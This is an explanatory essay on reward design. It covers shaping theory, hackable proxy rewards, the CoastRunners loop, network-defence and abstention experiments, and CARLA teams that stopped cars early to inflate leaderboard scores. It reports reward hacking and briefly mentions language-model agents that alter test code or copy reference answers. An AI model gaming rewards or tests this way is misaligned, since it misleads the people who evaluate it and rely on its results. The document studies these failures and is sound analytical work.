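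The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. For a simple learner that stores a separate estimate for each state and action, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as using the potentials as its initial estimates. Good estimates help it learn faster, but it has to correct bad ones, and the course notes *Reward shaping* warn that training can take longer as a result. The ideal potential would be the score the best policy can expect from each state, but a designer who already knew those scores would have little need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues estimated them in one of their tests, on a grid where each move loses the agent 1 point and succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, so a square ten moves away got a potential of -12.5.

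Finally, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of a bad score just as faithfully as that of a good one.

### When one score can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy score is hackable. They used the term broadly, for any proxy that ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true score.

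Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse plan above a better one, although it sometimes ranks them equal. A proxy that counts only the attic conflicts with the true score, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Giving every room 1 point can also conflict with the true score if the rooms differ in value. There is no conflict when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

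In this example the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If it may also act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans just the kitchen every day has a true score of 1 and a proxy score of 0. One that cleans just the attic on half the days, chosen by coin toss, averages 0.5 on both scores, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If agents may choose their actions at random, and neither of two scores rates all policies equally, the scores never conflict only if they rank all policies identically. In their abstract, they state that one of the two scores must be constant, which omits the case of identical rankings. Potential-based shaping depends on that case, because it changes the points without changing the ranking.

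The proof relies on a policy's expected score being a weighted sum. The points for each action in each state are multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, and the results are added. If two such scores don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them.

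The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, points that depend only on the current state and action, and agents that can choose from a continuous range of policies. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, that some useful proxy without conflicts always exists, even if it doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result needs one more condition. The condition rules out lists of only two policies, for example, because any proxy that tells two policies apart must rank them either correctly or the wrong way round.

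An evaluator comparing a dozen finished agents works with a finite list, while a developer training an agent searches a continuous range of possible agents. This fits the earlier observation that a crude score can rank agents well and still be a poor training target. But the result for finite lists only guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, and the evaluator's own score may not be one.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a dishwashing score that gives no points for solving climate change is hackable, but it poses little danger because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The theorem shows that designers can't rule out every conflict by choosing points carefully, but how often training leads to a harmful conflict is an empirical question.

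### CoastRunners

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that OpenAI had included in an internal benchmark of racing games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

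The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

The agent didn't tamper with the score. It could earn more points by circling the lagoon than by completing the course. Suppose a course has 60 targets of equal value, three of them in the lagoon, and one lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds. After 20 laps, or 200 seconds, the agent has as many points as a boat that hits every target on the course once, and every further lap puts it ahead. If each target counted only once, the agent would have to leave the lagoon to earn more. A bonus for finishing would help only if it exceeded everything the agent could still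 earn by circling. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it would have preserved the loop's advantage.

The comparison with people is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many people played or what they were trying to do. If they were trying to win the race, the 20% reflects a difference in aims as well as in skill.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback or training on many similar games, so that an agent picks up the usual purpose of a race. It also warned that training on similar games could teach an agent the wrong lesson. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

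### Later cases

Agents have found similar loops in other games. In the Atari game Road Runner, several researchers saw agents get themselves killed near the end of the first level so that they could play it again. In a 2017 experiment, researchers added a second program, trained on human examples, to block such moves. This program made mistakes when the agent was in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learned to get killed there.

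*Problem and Setup*, a builder's log of a real robot car, reports that the car first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could keep doing as long as it had enough space. The builder considered this correct under the stated reward and added a penalty that kept growing unless the car drove straight.

Many of the prominent reports from 2025 and 2026 concern a different problem, in which language-model agents alter test code or copy reference answers. Changing the points for events in the task wouldn't close those loopholes. Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem* gives a recent example where the formula itself explains the behaviour. It is an undated tutorial in the documentation of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training simulated robots, and covers small wheeled robots that should drive in a commanded direction.

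If the designer adds together points for forward speed and points for facing the right way, a robot can earn either without the other, so the tutorial multiplies the two terms. The values below are simplified to full speed and exact alignment.

| Movement | Forward speed | Alignment with the command | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, facing the commanded direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forwards, facing the opposite way | 1 | -1 | -1 |
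| Backwards, facing the commanded direction | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Backwards, facing the opposite way | -1 | -1 | 1 |

Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the robots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. According to Isaac Sim, this may even be desirable here, since the robot does travel in the commanded direction. A designer who disagrees could count negative forward speed as 0, so that reversing earns no reward. The example shows how easily a formula can go wrong, but it is a teaching demonstration, not evidence of an accident in a working project.

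### How often it happens

One documented case proves that an agent can find a loop its designers overlooked. When a report describes both the points and the behaviour, readers can often check with simple arithmetic why the loop scores more. But people write up surprising failures much more readily than agents that behave as intended, so the reports don't show how common such failures are. Ten published loops could come from 20 trained agents, a failure rate of one in two, or from 20,000, a rate of one in 2,000.

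Researchers have given impressions rather than counts of how often proxy rewards cause problems. OpenAI wrote in 2016 that imperfect proxies often work well, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

Single cases also make it hard to measure how much of the behaviour comes from a particular point value. Measuring this requires training the same agent again with only that value changed. The builder of the robot car nearly did this, but added another constraint along with the turning penalty, so we can't tell from the log how much the penalty contributed.

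## Experiments that vary the point values

Researchers who retrain an agent with one point value changed also need a measure of performance that stays fixed. If the shop's owner trains one agent with a penalty of 10 and another with a penalty of 1, she can compare them by how many orders each gets right and wrong, but not by their training scores. She also needs several runs at each value, because chance affects the result of training.

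### Rescaling the penalties in CAGE 2

All the points in the network-defence competition CAGE 2 are penalties. In 2023, Bates and colleagues trained the competition's winning agent 15 times with the original point values and 15 times with each of five altered sets. They scored all the trained agents by the original values. They used two scripted attackers. Bline starts with the network's layout and heads almost straight for the critical server, while Meander searches each part of the network thoroughly before moving on.

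| Points used in training | Original score against Bline | Original score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 0, -0.1, -1, -10 (original) | -16.0 | -17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | -15.9 | -43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | -16.1 | -17.2 |
| 0, -0.1, -10, -100 | -15.7 | -42.2 |
| +0.1 instead of 0 | -15.5 | -17.0 |
| +1 instead of 0 | -15.8 | -17.2 |

Changing the point values made almost no difference to the final scores against Bline, although the agents with larger penalties learned faster at first. Against Meander, two of the five altered sets of values led to losses about two and a half times as large.

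Dividing every penalty by ten can't change which policy is best, so the agents trained this way against Meander must have failed to find a good policy that was still available. Bates and colleagues suggest that very small, infrequent penalties give too weak a signal. They also kept the winning agent's learning settings throughout, and settings that suit penalties of 10 may not suit penalties of 1.

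The set with -0.1, -10 and -100 is harder to interpret. It penalises a compromised company server a hundred times as much as a compromised user's computer, instead of ten times, so the best policy may have changed too. The experiment can't separate that effect from a failure to learn.

A shorter test would have missed most of the damage. After 30 steps against Meander, the agents with the divided penalties had lost 7.1 points and the baseline had lost 5.6. After that, the agents with the divided penalties lost about half a point per step, roughly three times as much as the baseline.

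Small changes to the game also affected scores. The winning agent scored -13.76 against Bline in the competition, but -15.99 when Bates and colleagues retrained it after the organisers had fixed two bugs. That gap is larger than any difference between the reward sets against the same attacker, so comparing scores from different versions of CAGE 2 is a poor way to measure the effect of point values.

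Researchers have long rescaled rewards. The 2013 version of DQN, the program that later played 49 Atari games, counted every gain as +1 and every loss as -1. Bates and colleagues explain that this let its designers use the same learning settings for games with very different scores and kept large rewards from causing large corrections during training. Unlike multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, this clipping can change which policy is best. If an agent has time to hit either five targets worth 10 points each or one worth 100, the single target earns more under the game's score, by 100 to 50, but the five targets earn more under the clipped score, by 5 to 1.

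### Simple rewards against detailed penalties

The 2023 study changed the size of the penalties but mostly kept their structure. Later experiments tested whether a designer needs so many penalties. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared three rewards in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which an attacker moves along a chain of computers. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) extended the comparison to five rewards, two learning methods and a faster version of CAGE 2, with 25 training runs for each combination.

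The comparison between agents used the largest number of computers compromised at any one moment during each step. The usual rewards depend only on the state at the end of a step, so they don't reflect a computer that the attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step.

The table gives the results for a chain of 50 computers, where the defender can restore a computer or set up a decoy. The attacker strikes in 90% of steps and always succeeds unless it hits a decoy. If the attacker moves first, the best average the defender can achieve is therefore 0.9 compromised computers. The last column is for a harder version in which the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

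| Reward per step | Compromised, attacker first | Runs that reached the optimum | Compromised, order varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 0.90 | 25 of 25 | 26.98 |
| +1 if none is, -1 if all are | 0.90 | 25 of 25 | 18.04 |
| -1 for each compromised computer | 12.53 | 0 of 25 | 32.39 |
| The same, plus small charges for actions | 10.05 | 0 of 25 | 31.44 |
| -1 if all computers are compromised | 22.84 | 0 of 25 | 33.10 |

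The reward in the last row performs badly, as its designer could have predicted, because it gives 0 points both to a defender that loses 49 computers and to one that loses none. It also gives the defender less to learn from as its defence improves, because the penalty becomes rarer.

The penalty for each compromised computer does not have this flaw. It is much closer to the researchers' measure than a bonus for a clean network, which is the same whether one computer is compromised or 50. When the attacker moves first, the best policy under both rewards is to restore the newly compromised computer before the step ends. All 25 runs with the bonus reached that policy, but none did with the penalty.

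The simple bonus becomes too rare to learn from when the defender moves first and has no decoys. The defender can then finish a step with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens in 10% of steps. In the 2025 study, agents trained with the bonus in this version lost an average of 12.68 computers out of 50, against 8.30 for agents trained with the detailed penalty. Bates and colleagues conclude that a simple reward should match the goal and occur often enough during training.

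### The return to CAGE 2

The advantage was much smaller in CAGE 2 itself. Here the simple bonus gives +1 when the attacker controls nothing beyond the ordinary users' part of the network. The table shows the results against Bline, with the original score converted to a run of 100 steps.

| Training reward | Computers compromised | Worst 5% | Original score | Server disruptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
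| Simple bonus | 1.29 | 3.11 | -137 | 0.28 |
| Bonus, and -1 for a server disruption | 1.35 | 2.93 | -101 | 2.56 |
| Original CAGE 2 penalties | 1.41 | 2.02 | -99 | 0.03 |
| Only -1 for a server disruption | 2.77 | 3.64 | -225 | 4.93 |

The simple bonus led to about 0.1 fewer compromised computers on average. The original penalties led to better results on the original score and fewer disruptions of the critical server. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards partly because they lead to lower-risk policies, but in this environment the worst 5% of results were clearly worse with the simple bonus than with the original penalties.

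Which agent is better therefore depends on the measure. Counting compromised computers gives a receptionist's laptop the same weight as the server that runs the factory. Bates and colleagues defend their preference by noting that the agents trained on the original penalties let the attacker stay on company servers, one step from its target, which they consider untenable in a real network. That is a reasonable security judgement, but an operator who cares most about keeping the factory running could reasonably choose the agent with 0.03 disruptions.

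The original point values help explain how the agents behave. An agent loses 1 point for restoring a computer and 0.1 points for each step that a user's computer is compromised. Taken alone, restoring a user's computer improves the score only if it then stays clean for more than ten steps. A compromised company server loses the agent 1 point per step, so restoring it improves the score much sooner. Agents trained on these values restored company servers 57 times per run and users' computers 16 times. Agents trained on the simple bonus restored users' computers 63 times and company servers 3 times. They also made fewer restorations in total, 66 against 86, although their reward didn't penalise restoring. Stopping the attacker early apparently meant that fewer restorations were needed later.

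These counts may not describe every run. At the original point values, the events reported for the simple-bonus agents add up to a loss of about 73 points, but these agents lost 137 on average. Their median loss was 97 points, less than the 109 for the agents trained on the original penalties, so a minority of very bad runs probably raised the average loss.

A bigger reservation is that all these defenders were weak. The retrained winner from 2023 lost about 16 points in 100 steps against the same attacker, while the best average in 2026 was a loss of 99. The winner had settings tuned for the game and a built-in rule for choosing decoys, whereas the 2026 agents used a software library's default settings. The newer results show which reward helped a standard learning method most, but not that a simple bonus would improve the strongest known defender.

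### Good for ranking, bad for training

The detailed penalty in Yawning Titan would be a sensible way to rank finished agents, but it was a poor training signal, possibly because of its size. In a network of 50 computers, it can reach -5,000 over a run, while the simple bonus never exceeds 100.

Bates and colleagues found direct evidence that the size of the point values can interfere with learning. They took the simple bonus and subtracted the same constant from every step's reward. Every run lasts 100 steps, so this can't change the best policy, but at first it strongly affected how well the agents performed. This happened because the training software limited the combined size of corrections to the policy and to the estimate of future points, which their method, PPO, trains together. With a discount factor of 0.92, subtracting 1 point per step moves the estimate for a badly compromised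 network from 0 to -12.5. The large corrections to the estimate used up the limit, leaving little room to improve the policy.

After the researchers separated the two limits and adjusted some settings, the effect mostly disappeared. In the version without decoys, when the order of moves was fixed, at least 24 of 25 runs reached the optimum at every constant tested. When the order varied, 7 of 25 did at every constant. An experimenter who had stopped before these changes might have concluded that negative rewards make agents worse at defence.

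The researchers also tried a detailed positive reward, +1 for each computer that is not compromised. It did about as badly as the detailed penalty, so the sign wasn't the problem. But both detailed rewards produce large totals, so the harm could come from either the detail or the size of the totals. Dividing the penalty by the number of computers would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

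The first power-grid competition, in 2019, is a clearer example of the gap between scoring for ranking and scoring for training. Its score gave each power line points for unused capacity, and a line at or above its limit got 0. Reducing a line's load from 99% to 95% of its limit earned 0.08 points, but reducing it from 130% to 101% earned nothing, even though the overload was the more urgent problem. A continued overload could cause a blackout and a score of 0 for the whole scenario.

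The score works tolerably well for ranking, because an agent that lets overloads persist eventually fails and falls behind. But an agent in training needs earlier feedback. Marot and colleagues, who organised the competition, wrote that their score was "not a good reward function to learn from" because it gave no learning signal once lines were overloaded.

One of the successful teams trained its agent on a reward that differed from the competition score and strongly penalised overloads. The team started training on an easier version of the simulation, in which failures didn't end the run. The agent completed all ten test scenarios. This shows that contestants didn't have to train on the score that would rank them, but it wasn't a controlled comparison, because the team changed both the reward and the training schedule.

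The score also affected the human contestants. A single blackout was enough to lose the competition, so they concentrated on avoiding failure and put little effort into spreading the load. The organisers later calculated what an agent with full knowledge of each scenario could have scored. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and this ideal agent scores 100, one of the teams that completed every scenario averaged 72. The ideal agent acted every two or three steps, far more often than the contestants' agents.

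### Wrong weights and missing terms

In the network-defence experiments, the agents often scored poorly even on their own reward. An agent can also score very well on its reward but do the task badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on them, and compared the results with what they called the true reward.

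| Task | Fault in the training reward | Did larger agents do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Health costs too small | No |
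| Epidemic policy | Political costs left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No |
| Atari game Riverraid | Reward for surviving without shooting, instead of game score | No |
| Blood sugar control | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward depends on travel time, but the agents earned points for average speed. Small agents slowed the motorway traffic slightly and let the cars merge. Larger agents stopped the cars on the slip road indefinitely, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast.

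Four of the nine faults only gave something the wrong weight, and one of those made larger agents do worse. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or looked in too narrow an area, and four of those did harm. This suggests that leaving an event out of the score is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight, but nine hand-written cases can't establish that. Wrong weights that look harmless in one test can also do harm in another. In Riverraid, giving smooth movement too little weight caused no problem as agents got larger, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

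Two of the harmful cases also depend on which true reward one accepts. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital admissions and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because early restrictions are politically damaging. In the blood sugar task, larger agents lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues use, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. Many doctors wouldn't consider this treatment worse, though a patient who can't afford the insulin might.

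The more robust finding is that a faulty reward can look fine in early tests. In most of the cases, the training reward and the true reward rose and fell together, even in trained agents that had started to exploit the fault. A designer may see a good correlation in a small or barely trained agent and later find that a larger one does badly on the true reward.

### Training language models with different penalties

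Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models that may decline to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues found that penalties for wrong answers made a small model skip hard logic puzzles. They then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult school mathematics, and tested it on 2,538 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every version gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know".

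| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | -25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

The scores on the right are points per 100 problems, calculated from the percentages. Each of these three models scores highest at the penalty it was trained on. But Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with five penalties, and the matching model scored highest at only three of them.

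With a penalty of 1, the model made about five fewer mistakes per 100 problems than with no penalty, and gave one fewer correct answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 prevented another 3.5 mistakes but lost almost 25 correct answers, about seven for each mistake prevented. A school that uses the model for homework would be unlikely to accept that trade, but it might suit a task where avoiding one mistake is worth more than seven correct answers.

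On the logic puzzles, the model trained with the highest penalty, 20, declined every puzzle and so scored 0. Under the same penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle. Training with the penalty of 20 therefore failed to find a policy much better than declining every puzzle, even though one existed.

The model trained with a penalty of 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. The model with a penalty of 20 may have got stuck while it was declining everything. Once a model declines every puzzle, all its attempts score 0, and training has no better attempt to reinforce. Moon cites 2026 work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning also collapsed into constant abstention, so the problem isn't unique to this experiment.

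Rescaling the points in this rule might help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* keeps them between -1 and 1, using, for example, 0.15 and -0.85 for a break-even probability of 85%. Mohamadi and colleagues' form of the rule would give 1 and -5.67. The two forms have the same best policy because they differ only by a constant factor, but the rescaled penalties in CAGE 2 show that such a factor can affect what an agent learns. It would be worth comparing the two forms directly at a high penalty.

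To avoid training a separate model for each penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the penalty that applied in each prompt. This model made fewer mistakes when the stated penalty was higher, but the effect was weak, and the model didn't match those trained for a single penalty.

### Telling a model the penalty

Developers would save a great deal of effort if they could simply tell an existing model what a mistake costs. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests this with multiple-choice questions. Its prompt lists the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asks the model to score as high as possible. If a refusal scores 0, its four settings have these break-even probabilities:

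| Correct | Wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | -8 | 89% |
| +1 | -4 | 80% |
| +4 | -1 | 20% |
| +8 | -1 | 11% |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A model should therefore answer every question under the last two settings and refuse most of the questions it is unsure about under the first two. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their scores. The models made better decisions when the researchers had them answer the question, estimate their confidence and calculate the expected score separately.

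Results from other tests differ on how much models respond. Mohamadi and colleagues told leading models about the penalties, but the models hardly ever abstained on medical, science or mathematics questions. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, while abstaining every time would score 0. Moon also reports a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained too often, on 47% of questions, although its instructions set the confidence threshold at only 10%.

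The wording explains part of the disagreement. Moon cites several studies in which an explicit option or instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. An evaluator who adds a penalty and an "I don't know" option at the same time can easily mistake the option's effect for the penalty's.

Moon's own experiment checks for this by following the same questions across different thresholds. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%, never the reverse. Yet when the prompt stated the rule without limiting the form of the reply, raising the threshold lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, and in the worst case 40% of a model's decisions across thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its own accuracy. At a threshold of 75%, where a mistake loses 3 points and a correct answer earns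 1, all 12 model versions scored below zero, including versions of OLMo 3 that abstained on about half the questions or more but got too many of the rest wrong.

These were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Kalai and colleagues show that some leading models do better. But models did not follow the break-even rule closely in any of these tests. For now, a developer who needs a particular error rate should measure it rather than assume that the model will work it out from the stated points.

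### How far the results carry

A controlled experiment can show that a change in point values caused a change in behaviour, but only for a particular combination of task, learning method and settings. In CAGE 2, changing the attacker made a harmless set of penalties disastrous. In Yawning Titan, the simple bonus went from the best reward to a mediocre one when the defender moved first and had no decoys. Bates and colleagues also point out that their runs begin with the network clean or nearly so, which lets an agent earn the bonus from the start. An agent that has to cross a maze before it earns anything doesn't get this early reward.

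Designers who tune rewards by trial and error often test them on a single combination, so they may choose values that suit their learning method better than their task. Booth and colleagues studied this problem in a 2023 paper, cited in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), whose title includes the phrase "misdesign through overfitting". The shift experiment in Yawning Titan shows how this could happen, because a designer could have spent weeks adjusting the rewards to make up for a limit in the software.

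The shop's owner therefore can't assume that a penalty of 10 will work for her because it worked well in a study, but she can copy the study's method. She would train several agents at each of a few penalties, including one far too low and one far too high, and count correct, wrong and skipped orders separately. If an agent skips every order, she should also use its penalty to rescore the agents trained with lower penalties. If any of them scores above zero, the agent that skips every order has failed to learn, and changing the penalty may be the wrong fix.

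## A competition record: CARLA drivers that stopped early

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. Research teams submit driving software to its developers' public leaderboard, and the organisers test it on secret routes. In the leaderboard's 2024 challenge, the two leading teams programmed their cars to stop after roughly two kilometres, with more than 80% of the route left. A car that stopped there scored more points than one that kept driving.

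### How the leaderboard scored a drive

The 20 public validation routes in version 2.0 of the leaderboard average 12.4 km, and each contains around 100 hazards and other special situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car door opening. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The final score is the average over all routes.

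In the shop, a wrong order loses 10 points no matter when it happens. A vehicle collision in CARLA removes 40% of the points earned so far and also lowers the value of the rest of the route. After five such collisions, completing another 10% of the route adds less than one point.

If a car stands still for 180 simulated seconds, the leaderboard ends its route and moves on to the next one. The car gets no points for the remaining distance, but stopping carries no penalty factor, so it keeps the score it has.

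*LangProp* (2024), a paper on driving software, lists the same five factors for the older version of the leaderboard, which also multiplied them. The best-known loophole in that version was slow driving. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) recall in *PlanT 2.0* that version 1.0 had no penalty for it, and that cars drove so slowly that pedestrians became irrelevant. Version 2.0 added a penalty for failing to keep up with nearby traffic, along with much harder situations. Cars then committed so many infractions that stopping early became attractive.

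### The best place to stop

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where a car should stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car completes, and I the combined penalty factor for an average kilometre. After xL kilometres, the penalty factor is I multiplied by itself xL times, so the expected score is about

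100 × x × I^(xL)

The fraction x rises as the car drives on, while I^(xL) falls. The slope of the score with respect to x is

100 × I^(xL) × (1 + x × L × ln I)

which is zero when

x = -1 / (L × ln I)

The logarithm of I is negative because I is below 1, so x is positive. For their own driver, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43. The logarithm of 0.43 is -0.844, which gives x = 0.115. The car should therefore stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 km. The formula predicts a score of 4.2 points for stopping there, compared with 0.02 for driving to the end.

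An I of 0.43 corresponds to about 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre. This high rate is plausible, since Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, later counted 1.65 collisions of all kinds per kilometre for a version of the same driver.

The best distance, xL, is -1 / ln I, whatever the length of the route. At that distance the penalty factor is always 1/e, or about 0.37, close to the 0.36 that results from two vehicle collisions. A safer car should drive further before it stops, and a car should finish the route if its expected penalty factor at the end is above 0.37. On a route of 10.295 km, that requires an I of at least 0.907, or at most about one vehicle collision every five kilometres.

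The formula is approximate because it puts the average number of infractions in the exponent. Lucky runs raise the average score more than unlucky ones lower it. If all infractions were vehicle collisions that happened independently at 1.65 per kilometre, the best stopping distance would be about 1.5 km instead of 1.2. Zimmerlin and colleagues also used 1.5 km in practice, because they had only estimates of I and L.

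### Two teams that stopped

Zimmerlin and colleagues at the University of Tübingen entered a driver called TransFuser++ (TF++). They tested it on the validation routes three times with the stopping rule and three times without. They did the same with a version that had never trained on the town containing these routes.

| Driver | Stops early? | Route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
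| TF++, trained on all towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TF++, test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TF++, test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping raised the first driver's score more than fivefold, although its driving was no better and it covered a sixth of the distance. The scores without stopping also put the two drivers in a doubtful order. The one that knew the town completed considerably more of the route and scored slightly less. (The scores differ from the product of the two columns before them because CARLA multiplies on each route before averaging.)

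CarLLaVA, a driver built on a language model, won the challenge. MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*, reports that it scored 6.9, 23% ahead of the nearest competitor. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, explain that the car tracks how far it has travelled and stops after a set number of metres. It waits until the steering is nearly straight so that it doesn't park in a junction, where other vehicles could hit it. The routes were secret, so the team couldn't calculate the ideal distance exactly and tried several on the official server.

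| Stopping distance | Official score | Scores when resubmitted later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 | |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 | |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 | 5.5, 6.8, 5.3 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 | 6.3, 6.3, 4.8 |

Moving the stopping point from 1,300 to 2,100 metres added 2.9 points, more than twice CarLLaVA's lead over its nearest competitor. Some of that gain may be luck, since the repeated submissions with the same car and distance varied by up to 1.5 points. They averaged 5.87 at 2,100 metres and 5.8 at 2,400, so there is no real evidence that either distance is better.

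### Why a competition is useful evidence

In the network defence experiments, researchers chose the point values themselves and watched what their agents learned. The CARLA organisers meant their scoring function to reward good driving, but outside teams who wanted to win found a loophole in it. While an experiment can show that a loophole raises the score, the CARLA leaderboard shows that capable people looked for one, used test submissions to tune it, and won with it.

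Both cars learned to drive by imitating recorded driving from a rule-based program, not by training on the leaderboard's score. Their developers added the stopping rule by hand in response to the score's incentive, so correcting a reward function would have changed nothing.

It is much less certain how many teams used the tactic. According to CARLA, participants had "figured out over time" that completing the route wasn't the best way to score. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that no good submission had completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and conclude that all of them stopped early "either explicitly or implicitly". But a car that crashes and gets stuck also has a low completion rate. TF++ clearly stopped early deliberately, since it completed 68.5% of the validation routes when allowed to continue, and so did CarLLaVA, whose developers describe the rule. These two teams may not have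 had the idea independently, since Renz also belonged to the University of Tübingen and Zimmerlin and colleagues thank her for a "useful exchange".

We can't isolate the effect of stopping from the leaderboard, because entries also differed in other ways, such as sensors, training data and luck. Technical problems also left some routes out of TF++'s official results. The strongest causal evidence is therefore the comparison on the validation routes, where only the stopping rule changed.

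A real car ought to stop if it can't cope with the road ahead, but these cars stopped at a preset distance whatever was in front of them. CARLA's organizers objected that teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving, and that objection seems fair.

### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing I^(xL) with I, so that the penalty depends on infractions per kilometre rather than their total number. The score becomes 100 × x × I, which rises linearly with distance if the infraction rate stays constant. They call it the normalised driving score, although it does not use anchors.

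They also multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to keep results in the previous range, so the factor for a vehicle collision fell from 0.6 to 0.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues list a normalised score of 4.94 for TF++ when it keeps driving. With early stopping, its completion rate and penalty factor imply a score of about 2.

The lower factors also matter because a designer who removes the reward for stopping can easily make the penalty for collisions too small. Suppose a car has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without an infraction. If it stops, it scores 90. If it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian, it scores 100 × 0.5^(1/10) = 93.3 with the original factor of 0.5, which is more than it gets for stopping. With the lowered factor of 0.1, it scores 79.4, and stopping gives the higher expected score if the risk of hitting a pedestrian exceeds about 49%.

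CARLA chose a different formula. Since March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* have set the penalty factor at

1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
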